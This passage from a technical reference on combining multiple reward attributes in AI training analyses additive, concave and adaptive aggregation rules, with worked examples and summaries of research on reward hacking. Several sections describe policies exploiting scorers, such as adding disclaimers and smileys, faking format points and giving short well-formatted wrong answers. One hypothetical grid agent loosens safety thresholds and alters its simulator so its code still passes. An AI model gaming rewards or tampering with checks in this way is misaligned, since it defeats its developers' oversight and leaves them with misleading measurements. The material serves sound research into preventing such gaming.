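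This argument does not require the proxy to be a sum. The running example can be extended with a third attribute, candour about what the reply might have got wrong, which also takes effort but earns no reward. If the reward is accuracy plus presentation, the optimum is 0 accuracy, 10 presentation and no candour. If the reward is accuracy *times* presentation, the optimum is 2.5 accuracy, 5 presentation and no candour. Multiplying protects accuracy but not candour, because the reward leaves candour out. A straight sum can drive an attribute to its minimum even when the reward includes it, as happens to accuracy here.

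The argument can fail when scores are capped, because a capped score stops increasing once it reaches its cap. In the last row of the table above, the policy had 1.6 units of effort left over after reaching both caps, so it would gain nothing by cutting candour to free more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, but their content-recommendation example shows how it can be harmful. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of the squares of the four levels to 100. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, so it differs from total utility only in leaving out the other two. If no level can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximising the proxy instead gives about 7.1 each of revenue and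 engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A platform that started at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, would end up worse off. In their simulations, utility rose at first and later fell, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. For a utility level u, take all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. Suppose this set is *compact* for every u, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. Then for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits something, and every attribute it omits, there is a level B such that if the omitted attribute can fall below B, optimising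 the proxy will take true utility down to u or lower. The converse also holds, so if every such proxy has this property, the set is compact for every u.

Additivity does appear in one of their results, as part of a sufficient condition for compactness. U and C must each be a sum of one function per attribute, and the cost of another unit of any attribute must stay above some positive minimum. The utility gained per unit of resources must also never rise as an attribute increases, and must eventually approach zero. These are assumptions about people's values and the world's constraints, so they don't show that additive rewards are especially dangerous.

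In the philosophy preprint *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that compactness is the wrong test for whether optimising a proxy does harm. One reason is that the lower bounds on the attributes may prevent the harm. Suppose true utility is x + y, where both are at least zero and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Maximising x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This is worse than starting at (3, 3) but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), and compactness holds in both cases. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Squashing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 makes the condition fail, but maximising x still leads to the same lopsided state.

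Compactness also fails when costs and utility are both linear, and in that case omitting an attribute from the reward can be harmless. If the developer in the running example values both attributes equally, a reward for presentation alone leads to 10 points of presentation, which is what the developer would have chosen. Theorem 1 still holds despite these objections, but whether minimising an omitted attribute does harm depends on its value, its cost and how low it can go.

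Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent has no concern for people's utility beyond the proxy, but Wang and Huang allow for some. In their model, the agent weights each attribute by a blend of its weight in the reward, which is zero for an omitted attribute, and the developer's true weight. They prove that the agent never gives an omitted attribute more effort than is ideal, and gives it strictly less if both the agent's allocation and the ideal one give every attribute some effort. They present this as an instance of a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

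Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which attributes will get too little effort, the blended weight divided by the true weight. They claim that, if effort is equally productive everywhere, an attribute in the reward gets too little whenever its index is below 1. This can't be right in general, because only the indices' relative sizes matter. For example, two attributes could each have a true weight of 1, with one given a reward weight of 0.5 and the other omitted. If the blend is half and half, their indices are 0.75 and 0.5. Since the budget is fixed, the effort lost by the omitted attribute goes to the other one, whose index is also below 1.

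A developer can test for omissions by holding some requirements back from training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare a model's average squared violation, which lies between 0 and 1, on its training requirements with its average on fresh ones. With the simpler of their two methods, even a fairly coarse estimate of the difference, within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, takes 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples of each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements. The guarantee also covers only the population from which the developer draws requirements, so the test can't detect an attribute that nobody thought to write down.

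### When the reward includes every attribute

Including everything people value doesn't solve the problem if the agent trades the attributes off differently than people do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in the preprint *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. People's value U and the agent's value V are continuous functions of the same attributes, and both are strictly increasing in every attribute. The set of feasible attribute levels is bounded. Its *frontier* consists of the points, including those on the set's boundary, from which no attribute can be raised without lowering another.

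For a level η below the best that people could get, they call V *η-catastrophic* if optimising it harder and harder eventually brings people's expected value down to η or lower. This must happen for every starting distribution over states and every optimisation method that meets their definition. They prove that an η-catastrophic V exists if and only if people value some point on the frontier at η or less.

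Suppose again that a point of accuracy is worth 3 to the developer and a point of presentation is worth 1. The frontier runs from 5 points of accuracy, worth 15, to 10 points of presentation, worth 10. An optimiser with accurate scores can therefore do no worse than 10, and maximising the equal-weight sum leads to that worst case because it selects 10 points of presentation. Cross and colleagues use the example of a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. For some V that increases in both, the optimum sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

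Total catastrophe, where people end up with the worst feasible value, requires an unusual feasible set. A feasible set allows it for some U and V if and only if the set or its boundary contains a point with no other point above or below it. One point is above another if it is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. An ordinary effort budget has no such point, because a policy can always do less of everything.

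These conditions allow V to be any continuous, strictly increasing function, and the one that the proof constructs to fit the chosen frontier point generally won't be a sum. A straight sum can miss some of these points. Suppose a policy has only three options, with accuracy and presentation scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). No positive weights make (4, 4) the best, because the average of the other two options is (5, 5), so at least one of them always scores higher. Adding the square roots of the scores does select (4, 4), which totals 4 while the others total about 3.2. The straight sum would be the safer rule if people liked (4, 4) least, but it couldn't select that compromise if they wanted it, whatever the weights.

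The theorem shows that harmful trade-offs exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in the preprint *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe. The reward can be a hand-written formula or a learned model, so this claim, like the theorem, doesn't depend on the form of aggregation. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

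Their proof puts a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain. The limit grows as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The proof makes the strong assumption that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no evidence about similar ones. (An extension lets outcomes within a group share a value, but the groups remain independent.) If people's values were a weighted sum of a few known attributes, a few weights would determine the value of every outcome and the assumption would fail. The result is therefore least informative about the case in which a straight sum would be the right reward.

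Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises, for example with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. They prove that, under a mild condition, training on a reward with even very little information about people's preferences can improve on an untrained policy if the penalty is strong enough. The proof shows only that some such reward exists, so a developer with a particular flawed sum still has to find out how far they can optimise it before the results get worse.

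## Diminishing marginal utility within each attribute

Applying a concave transform to each score before adding gives an optimiser a reason to spread its effort. Take the same policy as before, with 10 units of effort, a cost of 2 units per point of accuracy and 1 per point of presentation, and no caps. The developer now applies a curve from the ρ family to each score. The best plan depends on the curve, and on whether the presentation scorer has the flaw that lets the policy fake a point for 0.1 units:

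| What each score adds | Elasticity of substitution | Accuracy, accurate scorer | Real presentation, accurate scorer | Accuracy, flawed scorer | Faked presentation, flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | infinite | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 2√r | 2 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0.24 | 95.2 |
| ln r | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| −1/r | 0.5 | 2.93 | 4.14 | 4.09 | 18.3 |

With an accurate scorer, optimizing any of the three curves puts some effort into both attributes. Each curve's slope rises without limit as the score approaches zero, so the first small amount of either attribute is always worth the effort.

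Diminishing marginal utility also lets the designer control the mix of attributes through the weights. With logarithms, each attribute's share of the effort equals its share of the total weight. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, 6 units of effort go to accuracy and 4 to presentation. This yields 3 points of accuracy and 4 of presentation, a mix that a straight sum couldn't reliably produce.

### When a cheap fake starves the other attribute

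Once faking is possible, real presentation falls to zero under every transform, because the transform acts on the score and a faked point raises the score as much as a real one for a tenth of the effort. Accuracy falls almost to zero with square roots, stays the same with logarithms and rises with −1/r.

To see why, let ca and cp be the costs of a point of accuracy and a point on the presentation score, and let E be the elasticity of substitution. At the best mix, the presentation score divided by accuracy equals (ca/cp)^E. Effort is score times cost, so

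effort on presentation / effort on accuracy = (ca/cp)^(E−1).

The flaw lowers cp from 1 to 0.1, which raises ca/cp from 2 to 20. With E = 2, the optimiser's effort on presentation rises from twice its effort on accuracy to 20 times. With E = 1, the exponent is zero, so the split stays even. With E = 0.5, the ratio of presentation effort to accuracy effort drops from 0.71 to 0.22, and the freed effort goes to accuracy.

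In this model, making one attribute easier to fake drives the other towards zero only if the elasticity of substitution is greater than 1. When faking a point uses less of the budget, the policy can gain more points per unit of budget, but each extra point adds less to the reward because the policy already has so many. Above an elasticity of 1, the first effect is larger, and accuracy approaches zero as the budget needed to fake a point approaches zero. Below 1, accuracy approaches 5, the most that the budget allows. The algebra is ordinary consumer theory, but applying it to faked scores is this reference's own calculation, and it covers only the optimiser's incentives, not the details of training.

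Curves outside the ρ family don't have a single elasticity, but a similar test uses the product of the score and the curve's slope at that score. If this product rises with the score, more effort goes into an attribute as it becomes easier to fake. If the product falls, less effort does. With ln(1 + r), the product rises but levels off at 1. Accuracy falls from 2.25 to 2.03 when presentation becomes fakeable, and it can't fall below 2 however easy faking gets. If a concave curve has a ceiling, the product eventually drops towards zero, so making an attribute easy enough to fake frees effort for the others, much as it did under a cap.

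### When chasing the easiest reward is right

Curving the reward makes sense only if the developer's own values have diminishing marginal utility. Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some behaviour that looks like gaming a metric is the best thing an agent could do. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

His example is a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One gives reward for each turn the robot spends in a left-hand square, and the other for each turn in a right-hand square. Neither rewards the square in between. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the reward is 1 per turn. Staying on the left forever earns an expected 0.6 per turn. Walking back and forth earns 0.25, because the robot spends half its time in the middle.

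Suppose someone wants the robot on the right but must choose its policy before learning which function it will find more probable. They would also tell it to commit to the more probable function, even though the difference in probability is small, because an even chance of full reward is worth 0.5 per turn to them, which is better than 0.25. The probabilities work like the weights in a straight sum, so the robot puts all its time into one square, just as the optimiser put all its effort into presentation.

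Armstrong thinks people fear this outcome because they know their values aren't linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If each square has even mildly diminishing returns, and later turns count for less, the optimal policy keeps going back to both squares forever. Among his other conditions, the ideal reward function has to be one of the candidates, and the candidates need comparable scales, because otherwise the effort goes to whichever function is easiest to raise.

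One commenter on the essay objected that the rate at which returns diminish is hard to infer, and that a wrong rate leads to milder versions of the same problem. The effort-budget table gives an idea of how much milder. Suppose the developer's values follow −1/r but the reward uses 2√r. With an accurate scorer, accuracy is 1.67 instead of 2.93. With a fakeable scorer, accuracy is 0.24 instead of 4.09, so choosing too gentle a curve would do harm mostly when a scorer failed. Another commenter pointed out that diminishing returns help when attributes compete for a fixed budget, but can't resolve a conflict in which raising one attribute directly lowers the other.

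### A steeper penalty for low scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with curved rewards in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They took the idea from the *Inada conditions* in economics, which describe how the utility of a good, such as bread, changes with its quantity. More bread always adds utility, but each extra piece adds less than the last. The gain from another piece approaches zero as bread becomes plentiful and grows without limit as the supply nears zero.

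Their Inada reward transformation splits the score r at a threshold τ:

- if r is above τ, the transformed score is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1;
- if r is at or below τ, it is β·(r − τ).

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score. γ sets how fast gains above the threshold lose value, and β sets how heavily each point below it counts. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) With γ = 0, β = 1 and τ = 0, the transformation leaves the score unchanged.

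They illustrate the problem with a prompt from someone in a county jail who asks about common methods of escape. One response is helpful but dangerously harmful, another is acceptable on both counts, and the sum can't tell them apart. Here is a version with invented scores, using τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Straight sum | Only harmlessness transformed | Both transformed |
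|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2.61 |
| Acceptable on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Both versions of the transformation break the tie, but they differ greatly in how easily helpfulness can compensate for harm. If the developer transforms only harmlessness, the harmful response needs a helpfulness score of about 4.9 to tie again, compared with about 122 if the developer transforms both attributes.

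The transformation doesn't meet the last Inada condition, because its slope below the threshold is always β instead of growing without limit. If only harmlessness is transformed, a point of harmlessness below the threshold is worth exactly β points of helpfulness, no matter how harmful the response already is. In that region the reward is a weighted sum that puts more weight on harmlessness, so enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm.

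Maura-Rivero and colleagues used this version in their experiment. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with two reward models of the same size, which they had trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They chose the settings in the table above by searching a small set of values. They then used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to compare the trained policy's replies with those of a policy trained on the straight sum. Excluding ties, the new policy's replies won 75 percent of the comparisons for harmlessness and 52 percent for helpfulness.

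The policy trained on the untransformed sum learned to exploit both scorers. It added smiley faces and "I hope this helps!" to seem helpful, and disclaimers to seem harmless. When a user asked for more ideas about what makes up a culture, it praised the question and said it wasn't a doctor, while the policy trained on the transformed reward suggested community and a sense of belonging.

To find out which part of the transformation mattered, the researchers switched off one part at a time. The workshop version, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), gives these results against the straight sum:

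| Transformation of harmlessness | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Ties on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (γ = 1, β = 2) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 55% |
| No curvature above the threshold (γ = 0, β = 2) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 52% |
| No extra penalty below it (γ = 1, β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 82% |

Removing the curvature reduced harmlessness and increased helpfulness, leaving the average of the two win rates almost unchanged (0.625 instead of 0.635). Removing the extra penalty for low scores severely reduced helpfulness because the policy started dodging questions. The penalty therefore mattered more than the smooth flattening of high scores. Even without the curvature (γ = 0), a point below the threshold is worth twice as much as a point above it, so marginal utility still diminishes, in a single step at the threshold.

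The last row is hard to explain by incentives. With β = 1, a point of harmlessness is never worth more than in the straight sum, and above the threshold it is worth less. An optimiser would respond by becoming more helpful, but the trained policy did the opposite. Something about the training must have caused this, which is a reason for caution in generalising from one 2-billion-parameter model.

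### A ceiling on each attribute

An earlier transform, from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), limits how much one attribute can compensate for another by capping each attribute's reward. It builds on the *Bradley–Terry* model, which developers usually use to train reward models. In this model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is S(difference in their scores), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. A score difference of 0 means a 50 percent chance, and a difference of 2.2 means about 90 percent.

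They call a response "good" on an attribute if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The probability that it is good is then S(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score, and the transformed score is the logarithm of this probability:

u = ln S(r − r_ref)

The logarithm suits training with a KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 1, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the original model times e^u. Since e^u is the probability that the response is good, this policy is equivalent to sampling from the original model and keeping each response with that probability.

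Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference and the reward model may not detect it reliably. With the transformed score, the factor is 1.01.

The transformed scores for the different attributes are added together. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements on different attributes are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on *every* attribute. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that the separate scores can't determine this joint probability without an assumption of this kind.

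In their example, one response has a 90 percent chance of being good on each of two attributes. Another has a 45 percent chance on the first and a 99 percent chance on the second. The raw scores for each response add up to 4.39. The probabilities of being good on both attributes are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both.

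The transformed score can never exceed zero, because a probability can't exceed 1, and this limits how much one attribute can make up for another. A response with centred scores (r − r_ref) of 0 on helpfulness and harmlessness has a 0.5 chance of being good on each, so 0.25 on both. If helpfulness becomes perfect, harmlessness can fall to a probability of 0.25, a centred score of about −1.10, without lowering the combined probability. No amount of helpfulness can offset any further fall. If helpfulness starts at 2, it has less room to improve, and perfecting it offsets a fall in harmlessness from 0 to only about −0.24.

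The protection is much weaker for a response that is already bad on both attributes. Far below the reference, ln S(x) is almost equal to x, so the reward is close to a plain sum of the two scores. If both attributes start at −5, perfecting one offsets a fall to about −10 on the other.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, using a range of KL penalties. They compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. They used a larger reward model, which they hadn't used in training, to measure how often a response beat the starting model's median on both attributes. The transformed sum did better even when the policy stayed close to the starting model and had little opportunity for reward hacking, so in that range the advantage seems to come from balancing the attributes. Its lead grew much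 larger when the policy moved far away and the raw sum's results got worse.

In runs that trained on one attribute at a time, the transform also reduced two known shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to write lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a professional. These features still raised the raw scores, but once a response scored well above the reference, adding more of them increased the transformed reward very little.

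The choice of reference was essential. For harmlessness, the researchers used the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness they used a high percentile of the starting model's own scores for each prompt. With a reference score of 0 for every prompt, the log-sigmoid did worse than no transform at all. A Bradley–Terry model learns only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so 0 may be an excellent score on one prompt and a terrible one on another. The Inada experiment also used a threshold of 0 for every prompt, which has the same lack of clear meaning, but it still beat the straight sum.

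### Penalties that keep growing

*Maximin* is the rule of making the worst-off attribute as good as possible. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), the researchers looked for sums that come close to it without ignoring the other attributes. Their most successful function is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

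Unlike the previous two transforms, this one gets steeper without limit as the score falls. It maps a score of −1 to −1.7 and a score of −5 to −147. If performance is at 4 and safety is at −3, another unit of safety is worth about 100 units of performance at the current slopes.

Another approach that has been tried keeps performance linear and squares the safety violation, so a violation of size v incurs a penalty of v². This penalises large violations heavily but small ones very lightly, since a violation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of only 0.01. An optimiser would nearly always accept a slight violation in return for better performance.

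They tested the functions on simple agents in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent carries bottles to a destination and may drop one on the way, which breaks it. In another, it can save time by leaving doors open. The agent receives a performance score and a safety score, and the researchers measure success with a third score that also deducts points for lasting damage. They compared the new functions with a straight sum and with a threshold rule, which puts safety first until it reaches a set level and then maximises performance. These are the average results during learning:

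| World | Straight sum | Log and exponential | Squared violation | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.43 | 1.81 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 4.38 | −0.48 | 3.87 |
| Box pushing | −14.97 | −10.29 | −14.98 | 10.76 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.99 | 28.71 | 27.09 |

The log-and-exponential curve does much better than the straight sum in the first two worlds, slightly better in the third and no better in the fourth. But the straight sum did poorly largely because of its weights. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety score by 100, the straight sum's result rose to 6.05 in the world with breakable bottles and 10.86 in the box-pushing world. Multiplying by 10 raised it to 5.75 in the world with doors. A curve can therefore partly replace choosing weights, though it is also sensitive to scale. When the safety score was multiplied by 100, the curve's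 result with breakable bottles dropped to −3.49.

In these tests, the agent applied the curve to its estimate of the total future score from each action. The researchers then tried applying it to the score from each step instead, expecting the two methods to end up the same after enough learning. When applied to each step's score, the curve lost its advantage over the threshold rule with breakable bottles and did much worse with doors.

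Applying the curve to the total reward isn't equivalent to applying it to each step's reward and then adding up the results. Ten steps with a reward of −1 each add up to −10, which the curve turns into about −22,000. If the agent transforms each step first, the same ten steps add up to only −17. This choice doesn't arise for a language model that earns one reward for a whole reply, but a developer still has to decide whether to apply the curve to each score, the total or an average over many replies.

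### Yes/no scores

All the transforms so far need scores with many levels, because all a transform can do to a yes/no score is change its weight. For example, with the settings from the Gemma experiment, the Inada transformation leaves 0 unchanged and turns 1 into ln 2, which is the same as multiplying the criterion's weight by 0.69.

Most rubric rewards use yes/no criteria, so applying a curve to each criterion's score doesn't stop one criterion from compensating for another. The preprint *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how, under the usual weighted sum, a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Developers can address this by changing the weights or using a conjunctive rule.

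One way to get more levels is to replace each verdict with the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion. But another preprint, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), points out that a confident judge's probabilities are nearly 0 or 1, so the scores behave almost like verdicts. It proposes estimating typical low and high scores from the current group of outputs and flattening only the part of each score outside that range.

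A developer could also apply a concave function to the number of checks an output passes. If a rubric has four safety checks and the developer takes the square root of the number passed, the first pass adds 1 and the fourth adds only 0.27, so safety as a whole has diminishing marginal utility. Within the count, passing one check can still make up for failing another.

### Curving the total or the average

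Applying an increasing curve to the total reward, instead of to each score, keeps any two outputs in the same order, so attributes that were perfect substitutes still are. It can change the ranking of policies by average reward, though, and for yes/no scores the change may be unwelcome. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of output equally often, and the scorers check correctness and format. The table gives the objective for three policies under four rules:

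| Rule | Half pass both, half pass neither | Half are only correct, half only well formatted | All are only well formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of each score, then add | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of each output's total | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of each attribute's average, then add | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Applying a concave function to each output's total reward penalises the only policy that ever writes a fully satisfactory output. An output that passes both checks earns 1.41, less than twice the reward for passing one, so a policy earns more by spreading its passes over different outputs.

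Curving the averages instead means averaging each attribute over a batch of outputs, applying the curve to each average, and adding the results. Under this rule, the policy that never gives a correct answer scores below the other two, even though every individual score is yes or no. The first two policies get the same score because both pass each check half the time. The rule penalizes a low average on any attribute, but it doesn't require the attributes to occur together in the same output.

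Researchers call the study of such objectives *concave-utility reinforcement learning*. The preprint *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that if the function of the averages is linear, the problem is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on the summed reward. If the function is curved, the value of a pass depends on how often the policy already passes. *DecompRL* (2026) makes a similar point about a single reward on many problems. Applying an increasing function to the success rate doesn't change the best policy for one problem, but a concave one shifts training towards the problems that the model fails most often.

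Applying a curve to each attribute's average gives that attribute a weight in training equal to the curve's slope at the current average, so the weight changes as the average does. Suppose 95 percent of outputs in a batch are well formatted and 30 percent are correct. With a logarithmic curve, the weights are 1/0.95 for format and 1/0.30 for correctness, so a percentage point of correctness is worth about 3.2 times as much as one of format.

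*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, a preprint by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses a steeper version of this idea, one of several approaches to adaptive weights. It multiplies each attribute's weight by (1 − s)^n, where s is the attribute's average score as a fraction of its possible range and n sets the strength of the effect. With n = 1, format gets a weight of 0.05 and correctness 0.70, a ratio of 14 to 1. These weights are the slopes of the concave function s − s²/2, so the method resembles applying that function to each attribute's average, except that it also normalizes each attribute within its group of outputs.

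The reweighting can change whether training makes an output more or less likely. In a group of four where one output is well formatted and a different one is correct, the well-formatted wrong answer has an advantage of +1.73 for format and −0.58 for correctness. Without reweighting, these add up to +1.15, so training would make the output more likely. With the new weights, the total is −0.32 before a final normalization that keeps the sign, so training makes the output less likely.

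If the policy gets a high format score by faking it, the average format score rises and format loses weight, so correctness has more influence. As in the effort-budget example, this protects correctness but doesn't restore format. Wang, Chen and colleagues also warn that the policy may not be able to close the gap between an attribute's average and a perfect score. An attribute that the policy can't improve further keeps a high weight as long as its average stays low.

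## Training on correctness plus an easier reward

A policy in training learns only from the outputs it samples, unlike the optimiser in the earlier examples, which could compare every way of dividing its effort. The policy therefore improves fastest on whatever it already sometimes does well by chance. If one attribute is much easier than another, the total reward can rise while the harder one gets worse, even if every score is accurate.

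Yuan and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems using GRPO with eight outputs per problem. The reward added three scores with equal weight: 1 for a correct final answer, 1 for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, and up to 1 for length. The length score stayed at 1 up to 2,800 tokens, then fell steadily to 0 at 3,000.

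Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The sum of the other two scores rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, about four times as much as accuracy fell. The policy had started producing short, well-formatted wrong answers, with the profile [0,1,1].

The profile [0,1,1] earns 2, less than the 3 for [1,1,1]. But a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns only 1. If it appears in the same group as several [0,1,1] answers, GRPO makes it less likely, and the policy loses the reasoning it would need to reach [1,1,1] later.

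GRPO can reinforce correctness only in groups that contain a correct output, so as wrong answers become more common, the policy gets fewer chances to learn that correct ones earn more reward. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*. If every problem were equally hard, 91 percent of groups of eight would contain a correct output at an accuracy of 0.258, but only 53 percent at 0.090. Both figures are lower in practice because real problems vary in difficulty.

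### Weights that follow the averages

Their remedy is to recompute the weights during training. Each attribute gets a priority that is the product of three numbers:

- *shortfall* = softplus(5 × (average over all attributes − this attribute's average))
- *volatility* = 1 + (standard deviation of this attribute's score / its average)
- *progress* = softplus(−5 × (change in this attribute's average since the last step))

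Here softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x), which is near zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. All averages are running averages, and the constants are the defaults for mathematics. The weights are the priorities rescaled to average 1. An attribute therefore gains weight if it is behind the others, its score varies a lot, or it is getting worse.

For example, the averages at step 40 would give weights of 2.87 for accuracy and 0.06 each for format and length. This assumes that format and length average 0.94 each, that all three scores are yes or no, and that none of the averages is changing. A short, well-formatted wrong answer would earn about 0.13, and a right answer that breaks both the format and length rules would earn 2.87. In a real run, the weights would start to shift long before the averages were so far apart.

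These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of competition problems:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, with accuracy counting double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| More for attributes that recently improved | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
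| More for attributes with low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues' three signals | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Only the last method produced a policy more accurate than the untrained model, but that policy scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length than the one trained with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, which often reaches the token limit before the policy can close its tags. Their method has the lowest unweighted mean of the three scores among the trained policies, so calling it the best assumes that accuracy matters much more than format or length.

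Most of the results come from single runs, and the default settings gave the highest accuracy of those Yuan and colleagues tried. The other settings gave accuracies of 54.5 or higher, which was better than any of the rival weightings in the table but not always better than no training.

The damage done by the fixed sum also varies widely. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, an older model that got only 8.5 percent right before training, the fixed sum raised accuracy to 15.9 percent, and the adaptive weights raised it to 18.6 percent with hardly any loss of format or length. On questions that need long answers with citations, the fixed sum lowered Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8 while raising citation quality from 38.9 to 71.7. The adaptive weights raised correctness to 65.3 and citation quality to 77.0. In one such failure, the policy cited a document containing the right answer, Rob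 Davies, but wrote a fluent description of a government department instead of giving his name.

### A model of the drift

Li and colleagues, whose policy learned to answer the remainder problem in 8 tokens, explain mathematically why this happens. They model training as a single prompt with three possible actions. One action never receives any reward. The *easy action* always satisfies an auxiliary attribute, such as brevity, and is occasionally correct. The *intended action* is an attempt to solve the problem.

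Two parameters describe the outcomes. The compatibility, η (eta), is the chance that an output satisfies both attributes at once, which is the same for both actions. The success rate, ρ (rho, unrelated to the curvature parameter used earlier), is the chance that the intended action is correct in the remaining cases. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the probabilities are:

| Action | Correct and brief | Brief only | Correct only | Neither |
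|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Intended | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Under an equal-weight sum, the easy action earns 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 = 1.10 on average, and the intended action earns 0.10 × 2 + 0.81 = 1.01. The difference of 0.09 is the probability that the intended action fails. In general, the difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive unless the intended action never fails or every output satisfies both attributes.

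Suppose the developer puts a value of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity. The easy action is then worth 0.19 and the intended one 0.83, yet the sum gives the easy action the higher reward, even though both scores are correct. If the developer valued the attributes equally, the easy action would be the right choice, so whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the developer's true values. Li and colleagues show that the condition for reward hacking is ρ·wP > wA, where wP and wA are the true values of correctness and brevity.

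Their Theorem 1 says that training ends with the easy action's probability approaching 1, from any starting policy that gives all three actions some probability. It assumes that:

- the aggregation rule treats the two attributes interchangeably, pays more for one than for neither, and never pays less for both than for one;
- η and ρ are both below 1;
- GRPO compares at least two outputs at a time, and each random update is replaced by its average.

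The theorem covers the sum, any increasing function of the sum, and a rule that gives a reward of 1 if either attribute holds. It also applies to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The drift can be slow to appear, so the reward can seem to be working early in training. In one calculation, the policy starts by taking a useless action that earns nothing half the time, the intended action 45 percent of the time and the easy one 5 percent. At first the intended action becomes more common, because both it and the easy action beat the useless one and GRPO changes the odds of frequent actions faster. Once the useless action has almost gone, the gap of 0.09 shifts the policy from the intended action to the easy one, which reaches 99 percent after about 10,000 updates.

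### Why a small weight can still fail

Giving brevity less weight works well in the model if the algorithm doesn't rescale the rewards in each group. The intended action then wins whenever brevity's weight is less than ρ times that of correctness. GRPO does rescale them, dividing by the standard deviation, which changes this result on hard prompts.

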